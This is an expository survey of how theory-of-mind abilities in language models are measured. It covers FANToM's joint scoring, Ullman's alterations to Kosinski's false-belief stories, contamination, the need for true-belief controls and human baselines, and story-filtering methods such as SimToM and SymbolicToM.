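| CogToM | Moved-object false beliefs | See-Know, emotions and non-literal language |

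### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

Stories often state who knows what, with sentences such as "Carlos did not see this". People seldom say such things in conversation, so *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses small talk instead, with 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. Someone leaves to fetch a coffee or see to a pet, the others carry on talking, and the absent person comes back or a new one joins. The reader has to use the order of the remarks to work out who heard what.

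In the paper's main example, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Kim and colleagues ask about this fact in six ways:

- What breed would Kailey think the dog is? The model answers in its own words.
- The same question, with a choice between "golden retriever" and an answer based only on what Kailey heard.
- Which characters know the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" The model must list them.
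- The same question for each character separately, answered yes or no.
- Which characters know that Linda has a golden retriever? Again the model must list them.
- That question for each character, answered yes or no.

The first two are belief questions. Kim and colleagues call the middle pair *answerability* questions, because the model must find the fact for itself before deciding who knows it. The last two are *information-access* questions, which state the fact. Kailey's filtered conversation is enough to answer the belief questions, though the reader often has to notice that it contains no answer and conclude that she doesn't know. The other four questions require comparing what was said with what each person heard.

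An older OpenAI model wrote the conversations. GPT-4 then identified what the absent person had missed and answered each factual question twice, once from the part of the conversation that person missed and once from the part they heard. Crowdworkers checked the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and the researchers removed the 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong.

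### What joint scoring does to a score

All six questions depend on who was there to hear a piece of information. Someone who understands that should get all of them right, so Kim and colleagues give credit for a set only if every answer in it is correct. Their "All" score leaves out the belief question that the model answers in its own words, and "All*" includes it. Earlier benchmarks had similar rules. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, that ToMi had a "story accuracy" that required correct answers to all of a story's questions. BigToM credits a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the true-belief version right.

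Joint scores fall quickly even when the individual answers are good. If a model answers each of six questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of six correct answers is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

The errors need not be independent, however. If the model always fails on the same sets, the joint score is 90%. If it never makes two errors in the same set, the errors on each of the six questions fall in a different 10% of the sets, and the joint score is 40%. The same accuracy on individual questions can therefore produce any joint score from 40% to 90%. Clustered errors suggest that a few sets are hard or badly written, while scattered errors suggest that the model answers each question separately.

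In 2023 the best version of GPT-4 scored 12.3% on "All" when it answered without reasoning first, and 26.6% when asked to think step by step. For those scores, it read short extracts containing the relevant part of the conversation. When it read the whole conversation, its scores fell to 4.5% and 15.4%.

Most of the failures came from the list questions. GPT-4 listed the right people only 38% of the time for answerability and 36% for information access, though it scored about 86 and 90 on the yes-or-no versions. A list is already a joint score, since one name too many or too few makes it wrong. With about 3.8 characters per set, a model that judged each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get about two thirds of the lists right. The comparison is rough because FANToM scores the yes-or-no questions by a measure slightly different from plain accuracy. Still, GPT-4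 did much worse than that, which suggests that it did not apply the same judgement about each person in both formats. Kim and colleagues call this pattern "illusory" theory of mind.

### FANToM in 2026

A 2026 re-run of FANToM tested newer models on 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. GPT-5.5 had the highest "All" score, 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for humans. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

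Models have clearly improved a great deal, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The re-run used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to mark the answers, whereas the original used text-matching rules that could reject a correct answer for its wording. The re-run also compares the new scores with GPT-4's 12.3%, but GPT-4's 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning is a fairer baseline for models that reason before they answer. FANToM has also been public since 2023, and training on similar material improves scores. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Flan-T5-XL, on part of the benchmark, it scored 53.7% on conversations about other topics, about twice GPT-4's 26.6%.

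The gap between models and people is also less certain than it looks. The 87.5% comes from 11 computer science students who got 28 of 32 sets right, with one student answering each set. With a sample that small, the true score could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also answered only three of the six questions in each set, the multiple-choice belief question and the two lists, because Kim and colleagues considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for people who had already made the lists. A model has to get all six right, so it has more chances to fail.

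Still, the students' answers were more consistent than GPT-4's. Their individual scores were 94%, 91% and 91%, which would give a joint score of 77% if their errors were independent. Their actual joint score was 87.5%, so all their mistakes fell within four of the 32 sets. The newer models still do much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing everyone who knows something.

Two kinds of error stood out in the re-run. In the first, the model treats information shared with the group as known to people who joined later. Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards with a story of his own. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew about Josue's trip. In the second, the model does not credit someone with a belief without explicit confirmation. Cash had heard Jada exclaim that Tatianna was turning a challenge into an opportunity,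 but GPT-5.5 did not treat this as sufficient evidence. Requiring too much evidence leads models to leave people off the lists.

The 2023 models mostly made the opposite error, listing people who could not have known. When Kim and colleagues asked them to reason step by step, most made fewer of these errors but left out more people who did know. Newer models' caution may therefore be a side effect of reasoning, though the re-run did not test this.

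### When the answer key is doubtful

One answer marked wrong in the re-run may have been right. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and announces that she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That reading is reasonable and arguably better. The confusion probably began with the model that wrote the conversation, which was told to have any character who joined come "back", whether or not they had been there before.

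One of the example items printed in the BigToM paper is doubtful. Azola believes a package on her doorstep contains a book. The wind blows it away, and a neighbour puts a different package there, containing a scarf. Azola "retrieves the original package with the book". The question is whether she believes the package contains the book or a scarf, and the answer key gives the scarf. The item is supposed to show that she noticed the switch. But if "the package" means the one she has just retrieved, she should expect it to contain the book.

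Items with wrong or disputable answers in the key limit the score a perfect reader can get, and joint scoring lowers that limit further. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong at random, about 11% of sets of six will contain at least one wrong answer, and a reader who answered everything sensibly would score about 89%. When a model scores close to this limit, researchers need to read its remaining errors one by one. Having the model explain its answers also helps, because an explanation can show that it followed a different but legitimate account of who was present and what they had understood.

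### Choosing an answer or writing one

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark and leave little to a marker's judgement, but the options give the model help that people don't have in real life. A model offered "Kailey does not know the breed" only has to recognise the right answer, while one that replies in its own words must produce that answer itself. Chen and colleagues add that choosing an option doesn't show whether the model understood the question, and Tong and colleagues concede that their format may miss how people use theory of mind in open-ended situations.

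FANToM's belief questions allow a direct comparison of the two formats. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 73% when it chose an answer and 65% when it wrote one. An early ChatGPT model scored 54% and 26%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so ChatGPT's 54% is almost no evidence of ability. Another OpenAI model scored only 18% on the two-option version, well below chance, so it must have regularly chosen the answer that contained what the character had missed.

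Written answers have to be marked, and the marking can introduce errors. Kim and colleagues converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and checked whether it was closer to the answer from the character's viewpoint or to the answer from the full conversation. They found that nonsense, such as a repeated name, could be scored as correct, so they also measured how many words a reply shared with the expected answer. A language model can mark more flexibly. ToMChallenges, which puts the same question in constrained and open formats, used GPT-4 for this, but Chen and colleagues caution that a model's marking may be only as good as its own theory of mind. Having people mark a sample of the same replies would show how often the model marks wrongly.

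Simple accuracy can also mislead when some answers are more common than others. If 40% of the correct attitudes in a test are "negative", a model that always answers "negative" gets 40% without reading the stories. Xu and colleagues use *macro-averaged F1* instead. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision P (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) and recall R (how many of the cases with that answer it finds):

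F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The final score is the average F1 over the possible answers. With three possible answers, the model that always answers "negative" has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1 for that answer, so its F1 is 0.57. Its F1 is zero for the other two, so its average is 0.19.

### How to collect a human baseline

A score of 67% means little without knowing what people would score on the same test. The existing baselines vary widely in how researchers obtained them:

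| Benchmark | Who answered | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 11 students, 32 sets, one student per set | Correct answers to three of the six question types |
| StorySim | 12 students, 50 questions each | 96% correct answers on stories in the hallway setting |
| BigToM | 20 paid participants | Correct answers on the main conditions |
| OpenToM | 3 annotators, 100 stories with 5 questions each | How far the annotators agreed with one another |
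| CogToM | Trained annotators who helped set the key | Agreement between pairs of annotators |

Agreement between annotators doesn't measure accuracy, because they can share a misreading, and even careful readers can disagree about an ambiguous story. On OpenToM, the annotators' agreement was 0.99 for first-order location questions but 0.86 for attitudes, so a model that scores 0.86 on attitudes has matched the annotators but still gets some answers wrong according to the key. For CogToM, the annotators' answers helped decide what counted as correct, so they can't serve as an independent comparison.

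The people who provide the baseline should therefore not be the ones who wrote or checked the key. They should read the same text as the model, answer every question that counts towards its score, and be marked by the same rules, so if the model's score requires six correct answers, theirs should too. Several people should answer each item, because one person's wrong answer could be a slip or the result of a flawed item, while an error that most people make suggests a problem with the story or the key. A few dozen sets are too few to establish a gap of ten or twenty points reliably.

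People and models should also get the same instructions, and either both or neither should see a worked example. The participants for BigToM saw one, and Gandhi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should give the model one too. GPT-4's joint score on the backward-belief questions rose from 40% to around 50% when it was given an example. Kim and colleagues gave their students only the instructions that the models received. Ideally, the students who take part should not all come from computer science.

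## Controls against right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a test has 100 false-belief items like the Sally-Anne story, and a model always names the place where the object started. It scores 100%. If the test also has 100 true-belief controls, in which the character watches the move, the model gets all of them wrong and its average falls to 50%, the same as random guessing between the two places. If a matched pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, the model scores zero, while random guessing would still score about 25%.

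The model in this example follows a *shortcut*, a rule that produces right answers without reasoning about what the character had access to. A good average can hide a shortcut. A model that gets 95% of the false-belief items and 60% of the controls right averages 77.5%, but it got both items right in at most 60% of the pairs. Other shortcuts need other controls, many of which researchers worked out in a dispute that began in 2023.

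### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's changes

The dispute started with 40 false-belief stories that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote in 2021. Kosinski (2023) reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of them. The test did not yet have true-belief controls.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of two stories about false beliefs. In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label, but cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box, so John should still believe the cat is in the basket. Ullman changed each story in four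 ways so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 still predicted it every time.

| Change to the story | Sensible answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | anything but a confident "chocolate" | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | popcorn | 97% |
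| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | box | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should conclude that it has memorised answers, not that it is 99% of the way to multiplying.

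Ullman's results also show how unstable a single answer can be. When the prompt for the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn. He had at first reported the opposite, and he traced the difference to an accidental double space in his prompt.

Kosinski replied that eight changed versions of two stories could not establish how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail on a transparent container because it doesn't understand transparency, much as underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. For the published version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), he rebuilt his test so that each of the 40 tasks had a false-belief story and three true-belief controls. The table shows how two simple rules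 perform on the four versions of the cat story.

| Version | Where John will look | Rule: always name the first location | Rule: always name the real location |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is away during the move | basket | right | wrong |
| John watches the move | box | wrong | right |
| Mark phones John afterwards, and John believes him | box | wrong | right |
| Mark takes the cat out, then puts it back | basket | right | right |

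The last control catches a model that always treats the character as mistaken, though it catches neither rule. Kosinski also swapped the basket and the box in all four versions, to catch a model that favors one of the words. Each of the resulting eight stories came with one prompt about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solved a task only by getting all 16 right. With two possible answers per prompt, random guessing would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts on average.

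Older models' scores fell sharply. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 had solved 70% of the original stories but now solved 5% of the tasks. A version from November 2022 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the tasks about moved objects. If its errors were independent, a score of 75% would mean it got about 98% of the individual prompts right. Kosinski compares GPT-4's performance to that of six-year-old children, but the children did not have to give 16 correct answers to earn a point.

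A model could still pass all the versions of the cat story with a more elaborate rule: name the first location if the move comes after "While John is away", unless somebody tells John about it, and otherwise name the real location. This rule comes close to tracking what John can find out, but it relies on set phrases, so it fails when he can find out in some other way, such as by looking through the side of a glass box. Ullman's alterations therefore test something that Kosinski's controls for these stories leave out.

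### The transparent container

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) applied Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's original set. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. The researchers also added true-belief versions of the container stories, for a total of 183 items, and tested 15 models. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, but got every question right in only 57% of the stories. An older GPT-3 model did slightly better, at 79% and 61%.

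In the true-belief versions, the label matches the contents, as with a bottle of beer labelled "beer". A model that copies the label answers both these and the false-belief versions correctly, so only the altered items can reveal the copying. On the altered items with a transparent container, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 18.8%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random between the contents and the label.

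*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) investigates why. In a typical item, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues took 14 such stories, added one missing step at a time and ran each version 20 times.

GPT-4 scored 20% on the unchanged stories. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, nor did adding that anyone can see inside. The score rose to 40% when the story said that Anna looked at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when it said that she looked "and recognizes what is inside". GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with that last addition.

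The extra sentence might have helped just by putting more text between the label and the question, or by drawing attention to Anna's mind. To check, Pi and colleagues tested other wordings. GPT-4 scored 27% when they wrote that Anna recognised what the label said, and 56% when they wrote that she "visualizes" what is inside. Both changes helped a little, but neither accounts for the rise to 90%.

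These results bear on whether the error concerns minds or the physical fact that people can see through a transparent container. Keller and Eisenmann favour the physical explanation, noting that language models have never seen a transparent bag. But if that were the whole problem, telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside should have helped. Most of its errors came from failing to infer that Anna, who had read a label on the container, had also seen and recognised the ice cream, which is a judgement about what she had access to. Pi and colleagues consider such inferences a crucial part of theory of mind, so they don't excuse the failure as a gap in general knowledge.

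They also reject the view that GPT-4 only matched patterns, because the versions it solved were no closer to the classic stories than the ones it failed. However, the sentence that helped most came close to stating what Anna knew. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could use this information when the story included it, even with the misleading label still in the text, but seldom inferred it.

### How much the altered items prove

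People sometimes get these items wrong too. Pi and colleagues point out that participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) did relatively badly on a story with a transparent container. A reader may assume a story mentions a label because the label matters. If people make the same mistake, a model's error is weak evidence that it lacks an ability people have. Altered items therefore need a human baseline as much as the originals do, and Ullman did not collect one.

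Some of the alterations also change more than one thing. In the version where Mark phones John, the story still ends with the statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", although he has just learned of the plan and believed it. The version that asks about Mark has a similar sentence about both men, although Mark moved the cat himself. A careful reader can reconcile these statements with the rest of the story, but they suggest the wrong answer. Ullman acknowledges that when a model fails after "in" is changed to "on", it may be misunderstanding the scene or spatial relations rather than minds.

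Newer models handle many of the alterations better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering improved on modified tasks. Their written reasoning sometimes identifies the story as a classic false-belief test. They may be recognising the format and recalling the usual answer, but the paper argues that recognition alone would not explain their improvement on other kinds of task. Ullman's eight stories have been public since 2023, so a model that passes them now may have seen them or many similar ones.

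### Ten kinds of change, with and without reasoning

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) altered the stories more systematically. They wrote seven basic scenarios by hand and changed them in up to ten ways, five taken from Ullman and five new. Together with Kosinski-style controls and reversals, these scenarios produced 1,088 questions. Six open models answered the questions directly, then again after writing down the character's belief following each sentence of the story. The table gives the average accuracy on some of the false-belief items, where guessing would score about 50%.

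| Change | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Irrelevant details added | 67% | 79% |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36% | 61% |
| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 33% | 24% |
| The character cannot understand the label | 35% | 27% |
| The object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| The character infers the contents from someone's feelings | 38% | 26% |

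In an example of the last kind, Esther has told her parents that the only sweets she enjoys are chocolate truffles. They leave her a gift box with a note saying they are sure she will like it. The box actually holds licorice, and she doesn't open it. She should expect truffles, but their presence in the box is not stated anywhere in the story, so a model can't answer the question just by removing the licorice from the story. If a container is transparent, a correctly filtered story still includes the contents, because the character can see them. A low score on these two kinds of item can therefore have different causes.

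Reasoning helped with the classic stories but made some of the altered ones harder. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a detail from early in the story, such as the fact that a character cannot read, loses influence as the model writes more steps. They also found that models tended to answer correctly when they had correctly recorded the character's beliefs. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.31 to 0.58 across models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many wrong answers thus followed from an earlier mistake in tracking the belief.

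The figures for individual models are uncertain because the percentages imply only about 8 to 14 answers for most kinds of change. For example, Llama 3's rise from 43% to 57% on transparent containers is two more correct answers out of 14. All six models date from 2023 or 2024. Nickel and colleagues excluded models trained to reason by default because they could not control the format of the reasoning. They also had no human participants. Their results are good evidence that a high score on classic stories does not necessarily carry over to altered ones, but little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

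### What word statistics can explain

A model may also respond to word order or the choice of verb. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, designed a test to separate these cues from the character's knowledge. They wrote 12 new stories in which, for example, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Each story had 16 versions. Sean watched the move in half of them and was away in the other half. The researchers also varied which location the text mentioned first and which last, and mentioned both equally often. The model had to supply the next word after either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

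For each version, they calculated

log-odds = log P(starting location) − log P(final location),

where P is the probability that the model gives to that word. A positive number means that the model favours the box, and a negative number that it favours the basket. This measure can detect whether Sean's presence has any influence, even if it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model's log-odds are 3 when he is away and 1 when he watches. The model has responded to the difference in the right direction, but it still says "box" both times and gets only one of the two right.

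GPT-3 was sensitive to what Sean had seen and answered 74.5% of the items correctly, compared with 82.7% for people. The human figure comes from 613 of the 1,156 participants. Trott and colleagues excluded most of the others for failing to say where the object was at the beginning and end of the story. Among all participants, including those excluded, who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The researchers have good reason to think many of the excluded participants were not paying attention, but the size of the gap depends heavily on excluding them.

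In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues repeated their test on a much larger group of 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only 14 (34%) were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, below the 82.7% from the original human data. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

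Both people and models also tended to choose the starting location more often when the final sentence used "thinks" than when it described where the character looks or goes. Trott and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the verb. "John knows it is in the box" implies that it is there, whereas "John thinks it is in the box" does not, and people often say the second when they believe John is wrong. A model could learn this association from text without working out what John saw. The study compared "thinks" only with descriptions of behaviour, not with "knows", so part of the effect could come from the difference between reporting a belief and describing an action.

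The verb effect in people was close to the middle of the models' range, but whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's. For all 41 models, the character's knowledge still helped predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for the model's word probabilities. The word statistics these models had learned could therefore explain the influence of "thinks", but not people's full sensitivity to what the character had seen. The sample left out the leading closed models, so the results don't set a limit on what language models can do.

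The word "thinks" in a question nudges a model towards the right answer on false-belief items and the wrong one on true-belief controls. A test that has only false-belief items and always asks what the character thinks will therefore overstate the model's ability.

### Training data and fresh stories

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test items or close copies of them. The surest protection is to write new items. Kosinski's assistant wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models Kosinski tested were trained on text collected before September of that year, so they can hardly have memorised those stories. Keller and Eisenmann describe another benchmark, ToMBench, which Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch for the same reason. GPT-4 scored well above chance on it but about ten percentage points below people.

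A model that has read thousands of texts in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away may easily complete a new story about a cat and a basket by analogy. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, argue that a convincing test needs radically different patterns, "not just novel particulars". They also propose that a model which wrongly infers a false belief when the container is transparent has probably learned from explicit training on false-belief tasks. Pi and colleagues' experiment makes this less certain, since GPT-4 usually answered correctly once the story said that Anna had recognised the contents.

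Kosinski accepts that models have learned from similar stories and considers this central to his argument. Children also seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories and conversations about people with different beliefs. He adds that a model can't succeed just by remembering a solution, because it must adapt that solution to three controls and four reversed versions. This is a good argument against simple recall, but it doesn't rule out that models rely on a more flexible set of learned phrases and patterns.

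Publishing a good test also makes it less useful, because models can then be trained on it. Ullman declined to provide a program for generating altered stories because developers could train models on its output, and a model might then handle most of the possible cases without learning the principle. In Shapira and colleagues' study, models tended to score higher on older datasets, possibly because they had trained on them or because newer datasets are harder. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a closed model was trained on a particular dataset.

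Even a model that passes tests with new kinds of story may not be using a process specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that components inside one model responded similarly to false beliefs and outdated photographs.

Nested questions have further shortcuts of their own, and in free role-play a tester must also find out how often a model would guess a hidden fact by chance. A sound test of what a character believes needs at least these controls:

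- **True-belief pairs:** a model gets credit only for solving both a false-belief story and its matched control.
- **Swaps and balanced wording:** the two locations, or the label and the contents, trade places across versions, and neither gains from its position or from the number of times it appears.
- **Questions about the facts:** the model also says where the object was and where it is now, so that testers can separate poor state tracking from errors about belief.
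- **Other routes to the truth:** in some versions the character learns the truth through a transparent container or a trusted friend. Each version changes one thing, and a companion version spells out the step the model may have missed.
- **Two forms of question:** one is about what the character thinks and the other about what the character will do.
- **New and unpublished stories:** some of them follow patterns that differ from the classic tasks, and don't just use new names and objects.
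- **A human baseline:** people answer the altered items and the controls as well as the originals.

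## Filtering the story to what the character saw

SimToM, the filtering method from 2023, has a language model filter the story to what the character saw before it answers. Many later methods either build on it or react against it. People can also do the filtering in the model's place to find out what a benchmark measures.

### The two prompts of SimToM

Wilf and colleagues took the idea from *simulation theory*, the view that people understand others by first putting themselves in the other person's position and then reasoning from there. SimToM uses a separate prompt for each step.

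The worked example is set in a café. A woman in green fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man in purple replaces the whole milk with oat milk. She then adds cinnamon without him seeing, and both watch the customer receive the drink. The question is which latte the woman believes the customer got.

1. The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events the woman in green knows about. The model should reply that she filled the cup with whole milk, added cinnamon and served the drink.
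2. The second prompt contains only that reply, followed by the question. The story no longer mentions oat milk, so the model should answer "whole milk and cinnamon".

If the question were about the man, the first step would keep the oat milk and drop the cinnamon.

The prompts in the experiments were longer. For ToMi, Wilf and colleagues added the rules that characters know about their own actions and everything that happens in the room they are in, and that they stop knowing what happens there once they leave. For BigToM, they told the model to return the story unchanged if its last sentence says the character noticed the surprising event, and otherwise to keep only the sentences before that event. The BigToM rule suits stories where little happens after the event, but in the café story it would wrongly remove the woman adding the cinnamon, which happens after the swap.

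### Gains on false beliefs, with and without the controls

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two OpenAI models in the study. The first number in each cell is for false-belief questions and the second for true-belief controls.

| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BigToM | 41.0 / 91.75 | 56.25 / 95.5 | 70.5 / 92.75 |
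| GPT-4, BigToM | 89.0 / 96.0 | 93.25 / 97.75 | 92.0 / 98.0 |
| GPT-3.5, ToMi | 67.25 / 54.25 | 34.0 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 51.0 |
| GPT-4, ToMi | 25.5 / 90.75 | 74.25 / 61.75 | 87.75 / 81.75 |

When GPT-4 answered ToMi's first-order false-belief questions directly, it got only 2% right, so it was almost always naming the object's real location. With SimToM it got 95% right. Its score on false-belief questions overall rose by 62 points, while its score on the true-belief controls fell by nine. On BigToM, GPT-3.5 gained almost 30 points on false beliefs and lost nothing on the controls.

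Other gains look smaller when the true-belief controls are included. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, rose from 47.5% to 70.5% on BigToM's false-belief questions but fell from 59.75% to 44% on its true-belief questions. It was probably treating characters as ignorant more often, regardless of what they had seen.

Some of SimToM's improvement on ToMi also came from the rules in its prompt. GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought score on false beliefs was 34%, far below SimToM's 81%. When Wilf and colleagues added the same rules to the chain-of-thought prompt, that score rose to 78.75%, while the true-belief score fell to 48%, close to SimToM's 51%. They concluded that the rules had not inflated SimToM's advantage, because adding them did not change how the other prompts performed. Chain-of-thought's overall score did change little, from 64.1% to 66.6%, compared with 72.8% for SimToM. But about two thirds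 of SimToM's remaining lead came from questions about memory and reality, which do not involve anyone's beliefs.

Wilf and colleagues also varied the procedure to find out which part helped GPT-3.5. When they asked for both steps in a single prompt, its false-belief score fell to 58.75% on ToMi and 50.75% on BigToM. When they kept two prompts but replaced the filtering with general step-by-step reasoning, it fell to 31.75% and 37.25%, so having two prompts was not enough. Three worked examples of good filtering raised the score to 85.5% and 90.5%.

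### A perfect filter as a check on the benchmark

In the most informative variation, four paid annotators filtered the stories for 100 questions of each type, without seeing the questions or the possible answers. They could delete text but not add any. GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly from these filtered stories on both benchmarks.

GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and it needed only sentences already in the story to answer the false-belief items. These items must therefore be answerable after filtering, though BigToM's questions about actions require one more short step. The items test whether a model can work out who saw what and ignore what the character did not see. A model could get all of them right even if it could not infer a belief from a habit, a clue or somebody's behaviour. Wilf and colleagues left out BigToM's backward-belief questions, which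 require that kind of inference.

Anyone who builds a benchmark can run the same check. If a modest model scores close to 100% on stories that people have filtered correctly, the benchmark measures judgements about what a character had access to and the ability to act on those judgements. A low score is harder to interpret, because the items may need an inference or the model may have misread the question. With the human filters, GPT-3.5 still scored only 82% on ToMi as a whole, which includes the true-belief controls and the factual questions.

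### Separating who perceived what from what they believe

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, split the task into two abilities and tested each separately: judging who perceived each event, and working out what someone believes given what they perceived. For this they built two datasets, Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM, which label each sentence of a story or remark in a conversation with the characters who perceived it.

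The eight models tested were fairly good at the first task, naming exactly the right characters for an average of 78% of the sentences in ToMi and 93% of the remarks in FANToM. The researchers then gave the models the correct lists and asked the original questions. The lists often didn't help at all, even though they should have made the questions much easier. Finally, the researchers used the correct lists to delete everything the character had missed from the text. The table shows the results on false-belief items for five of the models.

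| Model | ToMi, full story | ToMi, full story with correct lists | ToMi, correct filter | FANToM, correct filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 72.3% | 99.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 86.3% | 99.3% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7% | 38.4% | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3% | 32.0% | 98.0% | 16.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7% | 60.7% | 97.0% | 3.9% |

Claude 3 Sonnet scored 38.4% when it was given the full story and told who perceived each event, and 98.7% when the events the character missed were removed. Jung and colleagues attribute such failures to weak *inhibition*, the ability to answer from the character's view while the text still contains facts the character doesn't know. The format may also have contributed, because the models received the lists of perceivers in JSON, a structured data format, with names attached to every sentence, while the filtered story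 was ordinary text. Llama 3's score fell by 48 points when it received the lists, and a failure of inhibition alone wouldn't explain why correct information made it so much worse.

The ToMi results confirm that the benchmark's false-belief questions can be answered from the filtered story. Even a perfect filter is not enough on FANToM, because the joint score used here includes questions about what other characters know.

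In PercepToM, the method Jung and colleagues built on these findings, the model lists who perceived what each sentence describes, a simple program extracts the sentences describing what the character perceived, and the model answers from those. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on ToMi's false-belief items with this method. Its lists were correct for only about 95% of the sentences, so most of the mistakes must have been in sentences that did not affect the answer.

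### Other ways to build the filter

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, rely less on the language model to track what each character believes. Their program, SymbolicToM, keeps a separate graph of people, objects and places for each character's beliefs. After each sentence, it works out which characters are in the same place as the event and updates only their graphs. To answer "Where will Bob look for the celery?", it retrieves the sentences used to build Bob's graph and gives them to the model with the simpler question "Where is the celery?"

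On two new kinds of story, GPT-4 scored 58% and 62% by itself and 100% on both with SymbolicToM. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on ToMi scored 98.5% on ToMi but only 51% and 68% on the new stories.

On true-belief items, SymbolicToM's simpler question probably helps as much as its graphs do. Jung and colleagues found that even with a perfect filter, GPT-4o got only 66% of these items right in ToMi, compared with 100% with SymbolicToM. They suspect the question's wording is responsible. Asking where somebody will look may lead a model to answer as if that person were mistaken, much as the word "thinks" does.

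SymbolicToM assumes that everyone in a place sees what happens there. As Sclar and colleagues point out, somebody who "is in the USA" does not witness every event in the country. Even in ToMi's small houses, it can be unclear who sees what. In one story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver, who is still in the yard, moves an object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan does not see this. In a study with 20 people, 80% agreed with the key when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% agreed when he moved an apple to a pantry, since a pantry is probably in the kitchen, where Ethan is. Sclar and colleagues added sentences saying where each container was, and later studies used them too.

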